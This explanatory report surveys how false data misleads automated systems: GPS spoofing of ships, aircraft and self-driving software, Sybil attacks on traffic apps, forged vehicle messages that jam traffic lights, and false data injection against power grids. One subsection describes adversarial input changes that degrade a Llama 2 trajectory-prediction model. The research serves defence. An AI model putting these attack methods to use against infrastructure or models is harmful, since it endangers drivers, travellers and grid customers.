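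The collision of the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025 is another doubtful case. It happened during a surge in interference, and Lloyd's List reported that *Front Eagle*'s AIS had been disrupted, but the disruption came more than 24 hours before the collision. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates provisionally blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

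### Two aircraft

On December 2, 2025, an Airbus A319 operated by Dan Air was descending towards Bacău in Romania when GPS fault warnings appeared several times. The aircraft ended up about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam marking the line of the runway, although its navigation system still showed "high accuracy". The crew tried to get back onto the beam, received a terrain warning, climbed, asked air traffic control for directions and landed safely. This account comes from the Romanian authorities' initial notification, which BEA, the French accident investigation agency, published in *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*.

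The deviation and the GPS faults are on the official record, but the attribution to spoofing comes from the airline. Romania opened an investigation, and Dan Air separately published an internal review that found no permanent technical fault and named spoofing as the main trigger, according to the Romanian newspaper Deșteptarea. The notification doesn't establish whether the autopilot or a pilot was steering when the aircraft left its path, or whether the terrain warning was real. The warning system compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the ground, so a false position can set it off over flat land or keep it silent near a mountain.

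That system can stay unreliable after the false signal has gone. An industry working group called this its greatest safety concern in a 2024 report hosted by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Crews face the same difficulty as the robots that received false safety alerts, because a pilot who has heard many false warnings may respond more slowly to a real one.

The most serious recent case involved jamming by the US military. On May 14, 2026, a King Air C90 air ambulance hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing four people. Federal investigators found that the plane's GPS had malfunctioned because the military was jamming the signal throughout the area, and that pilots had been warned to expect this (Funk, 2026, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, Associated Press).

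This finding explains the loss of GPS, but investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash. *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin from the US Department of the Interior, says only that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of ability to navigate. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that controllers asked the military to stop jamming, then told it that jamming could resume because the aircraft was on a visual approach. The crew was therefore expected to be flying by sight, at night. The pilot had also been handling a rapid series of messages about the jamming while flying, according to *Rep. Vasquez Demands DOT and DOD Briefing Following Preliminary Report*, a statement from a New Mexico congressman's office. Nothing published so far suggests that a person or an autopilot followed a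 false position.

Some tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range use spoofed signals, and the Army placed jammers around the edge of the range to keep those signals from misleading civilian aircraft, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). The Army evidently judged that losing satellite positioning was safer for aircraft than receiving a false position. That is reasonable if the crew has other means of navigating and time to use them, but less so if the crew is approaching a mountain airport in the dark.

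### Self-driving software

In most of these incidents, people had a chance to catch the false signal before it affected the outcome. A self-driving car has no driver to check its position against the surroundings, but it combines satellite positions with data from other sensors, and engineers generally expected this to defeat spoofing. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation in *Drift with Devil* on the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo.

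The software keeps a running estimate of the car's position and corrects it with each new measurement. In simplified form, with estimate $x$ and measurement $z$, the correction is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the software's uncertainty about its own estimate and $R$ is the uncertainty of the measurement. If $P$ is 1 and $R$ is 4, a satellite position that is one metre off moves the estimate by 20 cm. If $P$ is 4 and $R$ is 1, it moves the estimate by 80 cm. The software also discards measurements that are too far from its estimate, but it tolerates a larger gap when it is less certain.

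Combining satellite data with lidar usually limited the error. In 71% of cases, even the most effective false signals moved the position estimate by less than 50 cm, short of the roughly 90 cm needed to send a car off the road. But sensor noise sometimes left the software unsure of its position, and false satellite data could then pull the estimate so far off that the software rejected correct lidar measurements as errors and followed the false signal alone. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

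They designed an attack that waits for such moments and tested it on six recordings of real drives. When the attack could last two minutes, it produced an error large enough to take the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points in every recording, and an error large enough to put it in the oncoming lane from at least 91.3%. In the one recording used for comparison, random false positions succeeded only 3.7% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the car steered to correct a drift that hadn't happened, hitting a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other.

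The headline rates apply only if the attacker has already found the best settings for each recording, which differed across all six. With settings chosen from other drives by the same car, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The starting points also overlap within a few minutes of driving, so the trials are far from independent. The attacker would have to follow the car closely while tracking its position to within centimetres. Shen and colleagues never tried the attack on a real self-driving car, partly because the law restricts spoofing.

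The results apply to Apollo versions that are now more than six years old. Shen and colleagues couldn't tell whether Waymo or General Motors had the same weakness, because neither company published its software. The review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed that researchers have tested few attacks against combined sensors, so later work has done little to settle the question. *Drift with Devil* is good evidence that combining sensors can fail in this way, but it isn't enough to estimate the risk for a robotaxi in 2026.

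### What the defences can catch

A cross-check on a position helps only if it doesn't depend on the same receiver. In 2022, a GPS unit on the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* malfunctioned, without any attack, and put a false position on the electronic chart, the radars and the AIS. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef, according to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*. Comparing these displays with one another would not have exposed the error, because they all took their position from the same unit. An officer could have exposed it by comparing the radar's echoes of the coast with the chart, or by looking for a known buoy.

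Inertial sensors do not rely on outside signals. They measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer uses these measurements to work out how far the vehicle has moved, but small errors accumulate. An uncorrected error of $a$ in acceleration becomes a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after time $t$. If $a$ is 0.001 m/s², that is 5 cm after ten seconds and 180 metres after ten minutes. Inertial sensors can therefore expose a sudden jump of several kilometres, like those in the ship data, but are much less useful against a gradual drift.

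For cars, Shen and colleagues recommend using a camera to check whether the car is still in its lane. Lane detection was already common in 2020, but Apollo used it only to calibrate cameras and Autoware didn't use it at all. Worn markings and deliberate lane changes would cause some false alarms, and an attacker could also try to fool the camera. Even a perfect alarm wouldn't give the car its position, and a car that can't find the hard shoulder may stop in a motorway lane.

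A receiver with several antennas can detect spoofing by checking the direction signals come from. Real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while a single spoofing transmitter sends all its fake signals from one place. This check should work well against simple spoofers, but Shen and colleagues warn that more advanced ones can evade some detection methods of this kind.

Authentication lets a receiver check whether navigation data is forged. Galileo's version, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), entered operational service in July 2025. The satellites add a code to the data they broadcast and release the key for checking it a little later, so a forger can't produce a valid code in time. The receiver needs software that supports OSNMA and a roughly correct clock to confirm that the code arrived before the key became public. A receiver that also accepts unauthenticated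 GPS signals may still be deceived by them.

OSNMA proves that the data came from a satellite, but the receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. If someone picks up real signals and rebroadcasts them, the codes are still valid, and the receiver can calculate the position of the antenna that picked them up instead of its own. Shen and colleagues raised this replay problem in 2020 as a general limit on authentication. But the extra delay appears in the clock error $b$, so a receiver with a good clock has some chance of noticing it.

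Authentication can't restore a jammed signal, and the backup may fail too. On August 19, 2026, a French Bee Airbus A350 lost satellite positioning to jamming over the Red Sea. During the descent to La Réunion, the crew found errors in the distances measured from ground radio beacons, a standard alternative to GPS. They landed by sight. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* lists the investigation as still in progress, and it is not yet known whether the beacon errors were related to the jamming.

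## Can false traffic, map and vehicle messages redirect cars and traffic lights?

False traffic data has changed the routes that live navigation services give drivers. In simulation, false messages from a single parked car have also jammed a junction by misleading the software that times its lights. The navigation and signal software in these studies worked as designed but relied on false information about the traffic, and no one took control of a vehicle or a signal. These are therefore mostly failures of fact integrity.

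### How phones show where the traffic is

Google estimates traffic from the speed of phones in cars and the number of phones on each street, according to the technology news site Gadgets 360. Many slow-moving phones suggest a jam, so Google Maps colours the street red. Users of the navigation app Waze can also report accidents and congestion.

Estimating traffic from phone speeds works as long as most phones belong to different people in different cars. Suppose five cars, each carrying one phone, are driving at 50 km/h on a quiet street, and someone walks along it with a phone at 4 km/h. The average speed drops only to 42 km/h, and the median stays at 50. If the walker carries 99 phones, the average drops to 6 km/h and the median to 4. On a road with 200 cars, the same 99 phones would leave the median at 50. Google's real method is more complicated, but any method that counts phones is vulnerable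 if one person can cheaply supply a lot of them. Security researchers call it a *Sybil attack* when one person poses as many users.

In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones through the streets in a handcart. This could turn a green street red on Google Maps and send drivers another way, according to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*. Android Authority, which sent a reporter to check that the stunt was real, reports that he used 99 Google accounts and 99 SIM cards. Google Maps treated the 99 phones as 99 vehicles. Checking each phone's location would not have exposed the error, because the phones' reported locations and speeds were accurate.

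An earlier attack on Waze used phones simulated in software, so it needed no real ones in the street. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) exploited Waze's weak location checks. A single simulated phone could report false congestion and accidents and make Waze reroute users automatically. A later journal version, *Ghost Riders*, describes how an attacker could create such phones in large numbers.

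As a defence, Wang and colleagues proposed that phones keep verifiable records of having been physically close to other phones. A simulated phone can't be physically close to another phone, so it would stand out. The method worked in large simulations, but it might be less effective against Weckert's handcart, because the phones in it were real and stayed next to one another for the whole trip.

Both demonstrations are old, and no one seems to have publicly repeated either on the current services, so people outside those companies can't easily tell how well the attacks would work in 2026.

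### Fifty genuine bookings

Customers can misdirect robotaxis by ordering rides they don't intend to take. In July 2025, about 50 people went to a long dead-end street in San Francisco and each booked a Waymo at the same time. Nobody took the ride, and Waymo charged each of them $5, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025). The organiser, a software engineer named Riley Walz, made the prank public that October.

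*A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning because of the pile-up. The Independent adds that the shutdown affected the immediate area. The details are less certain than the event because these accounts rely heavily on Walz's posts and Waymo didn't respond to Hong's request for comment.

Every booking came from a customer entitled to make it, and the pickup location was correct. The bookings were false only in implying that 50 people wanted a ride. Stronger authentication would not have helped, because Waymo already knew who its customers were and had their payment details.

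The same thing can happen without an attacker. In Atlanta, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into a residential dead end, turned round and left. Waymo attributed this to its routing, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, but did not explain what had gone wrong. Limiting how many cars the dispatch software may send to one street would help in both cases, even if nobody knew the cause.

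### False alerts sent to drivers

An attacker could also skip the navigation service and send false reports directly to drivers. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed people about such reports and then simulated the effect on traffic in Chicago. This attack relies on people rather than machines acting on the messages, and the team did not test it on real drivers.

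Waniek and colleagues showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident and asked how likely they would be to follow its advice and take another route, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of these, 89% answered 6 or higher, as did 97% of the 1,000 people shown a picture of a road-closure sign. Because people may overstate what they would do, the researchers ran the simulation with a range of compliance rates.

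The simulation covered more than 5 million trips in a day, with false reports about ten stretches of road. When half the drivers complied, 9.3% of drivers had a longer journey and 7.3% had a shorter one. Closing a road can speed up some journeys by moving other traffic out of the way. Choosing the ten locations at random delayed 5.5% of drivers and helped about as many. Delays of at least an hour were rare but rose steeply with compliance, from about 1,100 trips when a quarter of drivers complied to about 29,300 (less than 0.6% of all trips) when three quarters did.

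The simulated drivers chose the shortest route by distance and didn't change it when they met a jam. Real drivers with a navigation app would avoid some of the worst queues, so the model may overstate the longest delays. But if false data reached a service that chose the routes for a whole group of vehicles, close to 100% of them might follow the resulting routes.

Waniek and colleagues suggest asking people near a reported incident to confirm it. In 2021, Waze was the only common navigation app that did this, and it served about 11% of users in the United States. The Waze experiments show a weakness in this idea, since an attacker who can create fake users can also have them confirm a false report.

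There is less evidence about attacks on the underlying maps. A wrong road or speed limit stays on the map until someone corrects it, whereas a false jam clears once the phones leave. Volunteer-built maps also contain accidental errors. Waniek and colleagues had to repair their OpenStreetMap data for Chicago because volunteers had left out some streets.

### Messages between vehicles and roads

Some vehicles also broadcast data by radio, without going through a navigation company. Nearby cars can receive the data directly (*vehicle-to-vehicle* communication), or a roadside radio can receive it and pass it to equipment such as a traffic signal (*vehicle-to-infrastructure* communication). The basic message contains the vehicle's position and speed. Under the European system, a vehicle can send its location, speed, dimensions and driving plans up to ten times a second, according to *Security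 analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (Laskov, 2026), a summary of a talk by the security researcher Q Misell.

Road agencies want these messages because the messages can warn drivers about things out of sight. METRO Magazine describes plans in Georgia to warn drivers about hard braking, roadworks and cars running red lights, and to give emergency vehicles priority at traffic lights.

The radio link doesn't authenticate anyone, because the vehicles don't need a SIM card or a connection to a phone network. Lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (2026) explain that security comes from a separate standard, IEEE 1609.2. The sender signs each message with a secret digital key, and a certificate shows that a recognised authority approved that key. The receiver can then check that the message came from an approved sender and wasn't changed on the way.

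A valid signature shows who sent a message, or at least that the sender holds an approved key, but not that the message is true. A car can validly sign a false position, just as a ship could.

The system also protects drivers' privacy. Cars sign messages under pseudonyms that only designated authorities can link to a particular vehicle. Without pseudonyms, anyone with a radio could track a car by its broadcasts. However, a car that receives a suspicious message can't find out who sent it, although it can still ignore the message.

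Signatures are also only as reliable as the organisations that issue the certificates. According to Laskov, Misell considers the European system's design acceptable but its implementation a problem, and sees the organisations responsible for establishing trust as its weakest link.

### One false car at a junction

Chen, Yin and colleagues tested how false but correctly signed vehicle messages could affect a traffic signal system called I-SIG (*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, NDSS 2018). I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation had sponsored, uses messages from approaching cars to decide how long each green light should last. In trials at real junctions in Arizona and California, it had cut total delay by 26.6%.

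The attacker in the study controls the radio unit in one car, which can be parked near the junction. The car signs its messages with its own valid certificate but reports a false position and speed. I-SIG checks that each reported position is within the area of the junction, but a false position can pass this check.

One car can have a large influence on a traffic-light system that minimises the total delay of more than 100, and Chen and colleagues traced this to a compromise in the system's design. The roadside computer has only a few seconds to produce a plan, so by default it looks just two stages ahead, and each direction gets one green light in that time. The software therefore has to fit every expected car into that one green, including the last to arrive. A false message reporting a single late arrival can keep the light green for an empty road while the other cars wait.

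To find the worst case, Chen and colleagues tried every possible false message on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. The most harmful message increased total delay in 99.9% of them, by 68.1% on average. If I-SIG normally reduces delay to 73.4% of what it would otherwise be, the attack raises it to

$$0.734 \times 1.681 \approx 1.234$$

or 23.4% more delay than if the junction had never installed the system.

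They then simulated a real junction for an hour at a time, using traffic they had filmed and counted there. This time the attacker had to choose each message within seconds, on an ordinary laptop. The table gives the increase in total delay. Planning five stages ahead should reduce the attacker's influence, because the software can leave a late car for the next green.

| Share of cars sending messages | Increase with two-stage planning (default) | Increase with five-stage planning |
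|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Five-stage planning nearly solves the problem if every car sends messages, but makes it much worse if some don't. When fewer than 95% of cars send messages, I-SIG estimates where the others are. It treats a stopped car far from the light as the end of a queue and fills the gap with assumed cars. One false message can therefore create a line of imaginary cars, which get green time that real cars need. In the simulations, queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam in one run, 22% of cars took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

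That mixed period could last decades. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of cars would have the equipment only after 25 to 30 years, even if the government made it compulsory in new ones. A road agency that tested five-stage planning only with fully equipped traffic would conclude that the planning had fixed the weakness, and would then install it on roads where some cars still lack the equipment, which is where it does the most harm.

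The study tested the attack only in simulation, because causing congestion at a real junction would have been unethical. The attack worked within the minimum and maximum green times that the signal hardware enforces. It caused delay, and the study doesn't claim that it could turn conflicting lights green at the same time. Radio standards have changed since 2018, but a newer radio wouldn't remove the weakness, which is in how the software plans the lights. Whether a particular city's signals have the same weakness depends on their software. The buses in Utah can gain only a few seconds of green through their requests, so they have far less influence than a car had over I-SIG.

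### Catching a false message with a valid signature

*Misbehaviour detection* means checking whether the content of a signed message makes sense. A detector may reject a message if the car appears to have jumped 200 metres since its last one, or if its reported speed doesn't match its change of position. These checks catch faulty equipment and careless attackers, but are less effective when an attacker makes the false data consistent. Chen and colleagues expected them to fail for I-SIG because all the system's data about the attacking car came from that car. They recommend comparing messages with data from sensors that the road agency controls, such as cameras or the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines.

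False braking warnings are more dangerous than false arrivals at a junction. A compromised car with valid credentials can broadcast a false warning that it is braking hard, making the vehicles behind it brake for no reason. In *MIRAGE*, a research poster from Purdue University, Ka, Yeke and colleagues (2026) point out that existing detectors apply the same general plausibility checks to every message. They propose analysing the sender's behaviour specifically when it reports emergency braking. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which false messages could cause a rear-end collision in an automated platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate their driving by radio.

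A detector's errors matter because nearly all warnings are genuine. Let $p$ be the share of warnings that are false, $d$ the share of false warnings that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of genuine warnings that it wrongly rejects. The share of rejected warnings that really are false is then

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose that one warning in 10,000 is false, and that the detector catches 95% of false warnings and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine ones. Out of a million warnings, it rejects 95 false ones and 9,999 genuine ones, so more than 99% of the warnings it rejects are genuine. Its false-rejection rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for even half of its rejections to be correct. A high detection rate on a test set in which half the messages are attacks is therefore weak evidence that most rejections would be correct when attacks are this rare.

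A car's response to a suspicious warning therefore matters as much as the detector. Always obeying such warnings and always ignoring them are both risky, as with the spoken safety alerts that halted robots. A car could instead slow down gently while it checks for the hazard with its own radar or camera, though these sensors can't always detect it.

### Small errors in a language model's input

A false value can also be too close to the true one for a plausibility check to catch. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested such small changes on a language model that predicts where a vehicle will go in the next four seconds and whether it will change lanes. The model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, receives a written description of the vehicle and its neighbours. Wang and Liu changed one number about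 one neighbour, such as its speed, by up to 10%. They suggest such a change could come from a tampered vehicle message or a spoofed sensor.

On 1,000 scenes from recordings of German motorways, the most harmful change raised the average position error after four seconds from 0.70 to 0.90 metres, or 29%. (The paper's text gives 19% at one point, but its numbers support 29%.) The model's score for predicting lane changes, which counts missed and false predictions, fell from 92 to 81 out of 100. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

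An extra 20 centimetres is small in a lane more than three metres wide, so the lane-change errors are more worrying. If a car's model wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane, the car may leave too little room. But Wang and Liu didn't connect the model to a vehicle, so they couldn't measure whether any of these errors would cause a dangerous movement.

The attack also relied on knowing the path the vehicle later took, which a real attacker could not know in advance. It found the most harmful change by repeatedly querying the model and measuring how far each prediction was from that path. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what an attacker could achieve in traffic.

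A smaller model with 7 billion parameters was less accurate to begin with, but the attack barely changed its position error, which rose from 0.88 to 0.89 metres. Under attack, the two models were about equally accurate. Training the larger model to write out its reasoning before answering worked better. Its position error rose by only 12% under attack, and its lane-change score fell from 95 to 88. This requires extra computation, and a car predicting the next four seconds has little time for it.

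### What regulators and road agencies are doing

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers in many markets to maintain a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, as Hong notes. To counter messages from impostors, the regulation's annex calls for vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages they receive. Digital signatures meet that need, but they don't stop an approved car from sending false data. To protect against that, a manufacturer also needs a way to check the messages' content.

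California, where the Waymo prank took place, requires makers of self-driving vehicles to show that they can monitor, update and maintain their fleets safely, and to follow federal cybersecurity guidance. Unsurprisingly, these requirements did not prevent the prank, since Walz's group used the booking service as any customer would.

In December 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech began working with the state's transportation department to secure its highway systems, according to Georgia Tech (2026). Hale (2026), in *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection*, reports that they are studying the controllers that raise and lower gates on reversible lanes, where traffic changes direction at different times of day. The team is using a simulated copy of the network to learn how it normally operates, so that machine learning can flag deviations. Hale gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the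 project concerns the highway's own equipment more than messages from cars. A false reading could still matter a good deal, because the controllers also help verify that a lane is clear before traffic enters it from the other end.

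## Can false measurements, forecasts or news disturb power grids and industrial plants?

In simulations, false meter readings have misled the software that tracks a power grid's condition, and altered weather data have led planning software to schedule too little generation, leaving customers without power. Researchers have also disrupted laboratory models of a water treatment plant by blocking some of their messages. None of these experiments involved a working grid or plant, and most assume an attacker with considerable access.

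Nearly all of these are failures of fact integrity, since the software reads only numbers.

### False readings that agree with one another

A control centre can't directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid. It collects readings from meters at substations and elsewhere, and calculates the grid's condition from them. Engineers call this *state estimation*. Operators use the result to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more. In its simplified linear form, the model is

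$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ is the list of readings, $x$ is the unknown state, $e$ is the meters' small errors, and $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state. The software finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, which measures how far the readings are from what that estimate predicts. A large residual means that at least one reading is probably bad.

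Suppose two gauges measure the water level in one tank and read 101 cm and 99 cm. The best estimate is 100 cm, and each reading is 1 cm away from it. If someone adds 30 cm to the first reading only, the readings are 131 cm and 99 cm, the estimate is 115 cm, and each reading is 16 cm away, so a check that compares the readings with the estimate raises an alarm. If someone adds 30 cm to both, the readings are 131 cm and 129 cm, the estimate is 130 cm, and each reading is again 1 cm away. The check raises no alarm, although the estimate is now 30 cm too high.

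Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen with any number of meters. (They first published the result in 2009.) If the attacker's changes to the readings have the form $a = Hc$, the estimate moves by $c$, and

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

so the residual does not change at all. The check tests whether the readings agree with one another, not whether they are true, and the displays on the *Rosco Poplar* agreed too.

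This attack is hard to carry out in practice. The attacker needs to know $H$, which depends on how the grid is currently connected. $H$ therefore changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to tamper with the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or with their data before the control centre uses it. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that tampering with ten meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate. However, they had to be the right ten, and the simulated attacker knew $H$ exactly.

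The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids, so the authors expect that attacks based on it may have limited effect there. Experienced staff may also notice that something is wrong before acting on a false estimate.

One defense is to protect some of the meters. If a grid has $m$ meters and $n$ unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always find a falsification that passes the check. Full protection therefore requires at least $n$ meters that the attacker can't reach. The tank has only one unknown, so one protected gauge is enough. If a third gauge correctly reads 100 cm while the other two read 131 and 129, the estimate is 120, which is 20 cm from the third gauge's reading. This triggers an alarm, which shows that at least one gauge is wrong but not which one.

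The other defense is to add independent measurements. Some power engineers have used phasor measurement units, which measure voltages and currents at precisely known times, to check readings that no other meter could confirm. But these units usually get the time from satellites, so a forged satellite signal could affect their measurements too.

### Weather data and demand forecasts

A grid's operator owns its meters, but the weather data used to predict demand often come from an outside service over the internet. Because large generators take time to start, operators need these predictions to choose a day ahead which ones to run. They then adjust the output of those generators to match actual demand.

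In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered the temperatures supplied to three forecasting models they had trained on Swiss electricity demand. Changes of at most 4°F (2.2°C) raised the models' average error from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%.

They then simulated ten weeks of grid operation with false temperatures that made demand look lower than it would be. The generators the operator had chosen couldn't meet the real demand on 19 of the 70 days with one method of choosing the temperatures, and on 22 with the other, so the operator had to cut off some customers. Making demand look higher did less damage, because the operator only paid for generators it didn't need.

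The simulated grid was very simple, with seven generators and no power lines that could overload. Its operator kept a reserve of 3% of forecast demand, which is under 300 MW on a Swiss scale, while the false temperatures could lower a forecast by more than 1,000 MW. The operator also couldn't change its choice of generators during the day. A real operator could revise the forecast during the day, start fast generators or buy power from a neighbour, so the simulation probably overestimates the share of days with power cuts.

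A follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), used more realistic networks. The simulated grid had more than one and a half times the generating capacity it needed at the yearly peak, and nobody lost power when the forecasts were unaltered. By changing temperatures by up to 5°F, an attacker who knew the network's layout caused power cuts on more than 100 of 122 days, because the wrong generators were running. Falsifying the forecast for just one location caused cuts on more than 40 days.

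Both papers are only partly right to describe the attacker as knowing very little. The attacker doesn't need the forecasting model's internal settings, but does need either past data like those the operator trained on (the test used exactly the same data) or repeated access to the model. The researchers argue that an attacker could get that access where a utility buys its forecasts as an online service. The attacker must also be able to change the weather data on their way to the utility, which both papers assume but do not demonstrate.

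An attacker might instead alter the measurements a weather service uses to make its forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) studies whether altered observations can make a forecast predict false extreme weather or miss real extreme weather. A utility would then receive a false forecast from a genuine service over a secure connection.

A second weather service could provide a cross-check, like the third gauge on the tank. But two services can easily differ by a few degrees without any tampering, so a utility that treated every such difference as an attack would have constant false alarms. Small false changes to a forecast are therefore hard to catch even with an independent source.

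### When a small error stops a recovery

Forecasts may matter more after a blackout, when a grid has little spare capacity. Engineers can restore a damaged local network by splitting it into *microgrids*, small sections that each run on their own generators, and reconnecting customers in stages. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated this on a standard test network with four microgrids. They altered a few of the weather values used to forecast demand at seven locations, then tested whether the recovery plan would work under the real demand.

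The plan failed in three of the four microgrids, and altering at most eight weather values in three days of hourly data was enough each time. The consequences varied a lot. The table compares planned demand with real demand at the stage that failed.

| Microgrid | Planned demand | Real demand | Difference | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No stage failed | No stage failed | – | 0% |
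| 2 | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 0.3% | 22% |
| 3 | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 0.4% | 1% |
| 4 | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 0.8% | 81% |

The differences are tiny. In the Swiss tests, the forecasting models were wrong by 1.5% or more on average even without an attack, and demand is generally harder to predict for a few streets than for a country. A plan that fails when demand is 0.8% higher than expected would probably fail often because of ordinary forecasting errors. The result therefore reflects the simulated plan's small margin at least as much as the attack.

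Chao and colleagues attribute the failures to generators that can change their output only slowly once recovery is under way. The fourth microgrid handled 21 kW of unexpected demand at the first stage, when this limit did not yet apply, but failed with 22 kW at the second. The researchers recommend keeping more of the flexible generators' capacity free for the later stages. That would help whether an attacker or the weather caused the error.

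Saman Zonouz's power-system security laboratory at Georgia Tech has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI tools on the grid, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). Zonouz similarly argues that no tool will be immune, so the aim should be a grid that keeps operating safely when one fails.

### False prices for factories

Some factories use more electricity when it is cheap and less when it is expensive, a practice called *demand response*. They schedule production from price forecasts, so a false forecast could make them buy at the wrong time. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, tested this with a model that forecasts German electricity prices from predicted demand, wind and solar power and the previous day's prices. One of their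 attacks tried to reverse the pattern of the day's forecast prices, so that expensive hours looked cheap.

Large changes to the forecasting model's inputs could eliminate the factories' savings over running at a constant rate. When the changes were small enough that a person would struggle to notice them, the factories kept about 90% of those savings. This is reassuring, especially because the attacker in the test had full knowledge of the model.

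The loss was also only financial. A production schedule has to keep the process within its operating limits and meet demand for the product, whatever the price forecast. A false price can change when the factory runs, but it cannot push the process past those limits, provided the limits are correct.

The 90% may be somewhat optimistic because the attacks aimed to make the price forecast wrong, not to make the factory's schedule as expensive as possible. If a forecast is too high by the same amount all day, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest and the schedule barely changes. A smaller error that swaps the price ranking of two hours could cost the factory more. Kortmann and Cramer found that the direction of the changes mattered more than their size, and they recommend designing future tests around the schedule.

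### False discounts for households

An attacker could also send false information to a grid's customers instead of tampering with its data. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines a fake message offering cheap electricity during the evening peak. If enough people responded by charging their cars and running appliances then, they could overload the local power lines. Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to false messages that reroute drivers.

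The researchers first asked 5,124 people, recruited online, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to change their electricity use after such a message and to forward it to friends. To allow for exaggeration, the team converted the answers into probabilities in three ways. An answer of 5 became a 50% chance in the most generous version and 12.5% in the most cautious. They then simulated how the message would spread. If the attacker sent it to 30% of the population, between 9.4% and 26.8% of all residents would follow it.

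The second part simulated London's local grid. With electric cars in 15% of homes, between 5.6% and 100% of residents lost power across that range of responses. The result depends mostly on assumptions about how people would respond, so the study doesn't give a useful single estimate of the damage.

It depends just as much on one assumption about the grid. The main simulation took a heavily loaded network in which every line switches off if its peak load rises more than 10% above normal. The team varied this margin for a case in which 17% of people follow the message and 20% of homes have an electric car:

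| Spare capacity on each line | Residents without power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

Doubling the margin removes nearly all of the blackout. Real lines don't all have the same margin, and the team couldn't look up the true margins because detailed data on London's grid are not public. They assumed that the lines follow the roads, that every building is a home, and that each has only one route to its substation, so when a line fails in the model, everyone beyond it loses power. They also assumed that the utility doesn't respond. They argue that extra generation wouldn't help because the lines are the bottleneck, but that a public warning might if it came in time.

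Raman and colleagues excluded homes where software schedules the appliances, because a text message to the owner wouldn't affect them. Such homes, which were uncommon in 2020, respond to price signals from the utility. If someone falsified those signals, nearly all of the homes might respond at once instead of a fraction of them.

### News

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped sharply and recovered within minutes. Automated trading programs appear to have reacted to the report before people could check it. The incident had financial effects but no physical ones.

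There seems to be no documented case of a grid, plant or vehicle that automatically changes its physical operation in response to a news story. An operator could use such a system without disclosing it, so the lack of documentation is only weak evidence that none exist.

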